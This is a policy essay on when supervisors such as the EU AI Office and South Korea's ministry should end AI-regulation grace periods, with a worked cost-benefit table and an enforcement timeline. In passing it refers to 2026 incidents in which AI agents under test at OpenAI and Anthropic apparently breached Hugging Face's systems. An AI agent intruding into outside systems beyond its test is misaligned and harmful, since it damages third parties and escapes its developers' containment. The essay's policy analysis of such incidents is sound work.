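The timing of the July disclosures has several possible explanations. OpenAI went public 12 days before the fines began and Anthropic three days before, so both may have wanted to disclose before they could be fined. But OpenAI had little choice, since Hugging Face had independently detected the intrusion and reported it to the police. Anthropic might have found nothing that month if OpenAI had not gone public first, so the two disclosures are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

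If the research exemption covers these tests, the grace period may have made no difference, because the AI Office would have lacked authority over them anyway.

To do better than guess, someone would need to compare these incidents with similar ones that happened when the AI Office had its powers. That comparison could mislead if it were made too soon. By early December, people had had eight months to discover an incident from April but only two to discover one from October. If incidents take three months to discover, October would look safe because nobody had found its incidents yet. The AI Office could avoid this by counting only incidents discovered within, say, 60 days, both before and after 2 August. It would also need to know whether providers had started to search their records more thoroughly, which they probably did after July whatever the law required.

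### The case for and against postponing the high-risk duties

The EU faces the same choice with its other grace period. In the summer of 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment.

The EU extended its first grace period mainly because the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance were not ready. Without a standard, a company may spend a year documenting its software in a way that the authorities later reject, and the authorities may receive files they can't compare. The bodies that check certain products before sale were also behind. Incident reports are of little use unless someone is assigned to read them, and the European Commission has reminded member states that enforcement depends on their naming national authorities and giving them enough resources.

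The Commission is using some of the extra time well. It has published a draft form for assessing a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, invited comments until 15 January 2027 and asked organisations that use such systems to try it. A trial like this can show which questions people misunderstand before the law requires anyone to answer them.

But the authorities will lose a lot of evidence because of the delay. If they would have received 20 reports of serious incidents a month, they will miss 320 over the 16 months. They will also have no right to see how suppliers tested software that employers and lenders are using today. Careless organisations are unlikely to volunteer to try the form.

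Missing standards are a good reason to delay rules about how to design a system, but a weaker reason to delay incident reporting, because a company doesn't need a technical standard to report that its software wrongly rejected 3,000 applicants. The EU could have started with reporting, as it did in the Cyber Resilience Act. That would still have required clear guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance existed only in draft, so August 2026 might have been too early to start, but early 2027 seems feasible.

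The November 2025 proposal tied the delay to when the standards would be ready, with December 2027 as the latest start date for the duties for the listed uses. The final law sets fixed dates, which makes it easier for companies to plan. But the duties for the listed uses will not start until December 2027 even if the standards are ready in March, and companies will probably ask for another postponement if the standards are late again.

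### When another month is no longer worth it

A supervisor can think of the length of a grace period as a series of monthly decisions about whether to end or extend it. Each extra month gives the supervisor some information but also adds some expected harm, because companies take risks that enforcement would have prevented.

Suppose a supervisor expects what it learns in the first month to prevent €8 million of bad decisions, then €6 million, €4 million and €2 million in the next three months as the easy questions run out. Each month without enforcement also adds a 1 percent chance of a €300 million incident, which is an expected harm of €3 million.

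| Month | Value of information | Expected harm | Net gain in the month | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 8 |

The supervisor should stop after the third month, when the value of the information exceeds the cost by the most. The fourth month adds more cost than value. Comparing only the overall sums would miss this, because after four months the information is worth 20 and the cost is 12.

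When to end the grace period depends on how much harm each month does. If the harm is 5 every month, the supervisor should stop after the second month, and if it is 2, the fourth month's benefit equals its harm. The harm may also rise as providers release more capable models. If it is 2, 3, 5 and 8 in successive months, the third month's harm already exceeds its benefit by 1.

Some work takes longer than a month to produce results, and a supervisor should judge the months it spans together. Suppose a test starts in the second month and gives its results in the third, so that the information gained in the three months is worth 8, 2 and 6. If 3 is subtracted for each month of the grace period, a supervisor that ended the period before the second month, because that month alone looked bad, would get a total of 5. If it waited for the results, it would get 7.

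The most common error is probably to count everything the supervisor learns as a benefit of leniency, when it would have learned much of it even if it could enforce the rules. Suppose it gains 8 in the first month and 6 in the second, but would have gained 5 each month with enforcement powers. Leniency then adds only 3 and 1. If the drawbacks of leniency amount to 3 a month, the first month breaks even and the second is a loss. A grace period is worthwhile only for information that companies would hide from a supervisor that could punish them, or for the time people need to prepare.

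A supervisor can see whether these values are falling, even if nobody can measure them precisely, by counting how many of each month's answers changed a decision in its learning plan. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, which can decide for itself whether to extend its deferral beyond January 2027, could count how many of its latest help-desk queries raise something its guidelines don't cover. If almost none do, another year of queries would add little, and the ministry would learn more by resuming its investigations. It could still defer the fines for companies that need more time.

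### Steps for ending a grace period

A supervisor can prepare for the end in stages.

| When | Step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grace period starts | Fix the criteria for ending it early or extending it | End it early if a provider conceals a serious incident |
| Two months before the end | Publish the findings | Three of eight providers could not show when they had finished their tests |
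| One month before the end | Revise the guidance | Tests count as finished only when someone has signed the results |
| First month of enforcement | Inspect the known gaps | Demand the test records of those three providers |
| Next five months | Make important promises binding, or open formal cases | A provider commits to finishing its tests before every release |

If the supervisor writes its criteria for ending or extending the grace period after a year of good relations with companies, it will be tempted to choose ones that justify what it already wants to do. The criteria for an extension should be stricter than those for ending on time. For instance, the supervisor might have to name a question it can't answer with its powers, explain why three more months would answer it, and set a final date. A company's failure to prepare should not be enough to justify an extension, or the slowest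 companies would decide when enforcement begins.

In the EU, a serious breach of an outside organisation's systems would have been a sensible reason to start enforcement early, but the AI Office could not have done so because only the legislature could change the date. A law can address this by letting the supervisor use its investigatory powers during the grace period after a serious incident, as the Korean ministry can after grave harm. Near misses, such as OpenAI's warning signs in May, should also allow the supervisor to use these powers.

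The published account of the supervisor's findings should cover every row of the learning plan, including the questions still unanswered. Companies can then see what the supervisor thinks is wrong, and outsiders can judge whether the year was worth its risks. The AI Office's presentation to its advisory bodies in November 2026 covered suitable subjects, and publishing a version without company names would be a good start.

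Before penalising anyone over a dispute that came up during the year, the supervisor should issue guidance that settles it. In the EU, the obvious dispute to settle is over the research exemption. Companies also need time to adapt to new guidance, which may range from a week for a clearer reporting form to months for a new security measure.

**Inspections.** The AI Office's first copyright requests are a good model because the office sent them to companies that had not published a document or had not answered earlier questions. An inspector should also check one or two companies that look fine, in case the supervisor has misjudged them.

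**Commitments.** Lawfare compares the Act's binding commitments to a procedure in EU competition law that lets a company offer remedies without a formal finding that it broke the law. Both sides save time and the public gets a safeguard sooner, but nobody rules on what the law requires. If the Commission accepted promises of better containment from OpenAI and Anthropic and closed both cases, the next provider could still argue that its tests are exempt.

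### How soon to use the new powers

In July 2026, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that what the AI Office did in its first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Touzet wanted the AI Office to focus on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. In their open letter in November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others went further, asking the EU to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

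A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Critics had already taken the EU's caution for inaction, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that Europe had stayed silent about the Hugging Face breach. But Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was at least talking to both companies by 31 July.

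The EU has tried early enforcement before. Its Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened a formal case against X, followed by others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. According to Lawfare, none of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms that might have treated the law as a formality began to take it more seriously. The Commission had a larger and more experienced team for that work than the AI Office has.

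Supervisors also have political reasons to be cautious. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. A supervisor that expects such a reaction will want a very strong first case. It may also be tempted to wait for a perfect one, and providers may then conclude that it won't enforce the rules.

There is a strong case for sending formal questions early. They take little effort, a supervisor can withdraw or narrow them, and the AI Office had already spent a year finding out how much it could learn without them. It promptly sent its general requests, three weeks after its powers began. Its requests about the incidents became public only on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach in August, the same week the AI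 Office sent its general requests.

Fines are different because a mistaken one is hard to undo. If the Commission fined OpenAI for the Hugging Face breach and a court then ruled that the test was exempt, or that the conduct came too early to be fined, other providers would have less reason to fear the AI Office. The Commission could instead open formal cases by early February 2027, still within Touzet's six months. It could publish its reading of the exemption at the same time and reserve the first fines for conduct that clearly came after 2 August 2026, such as a misleading answer to its questions.
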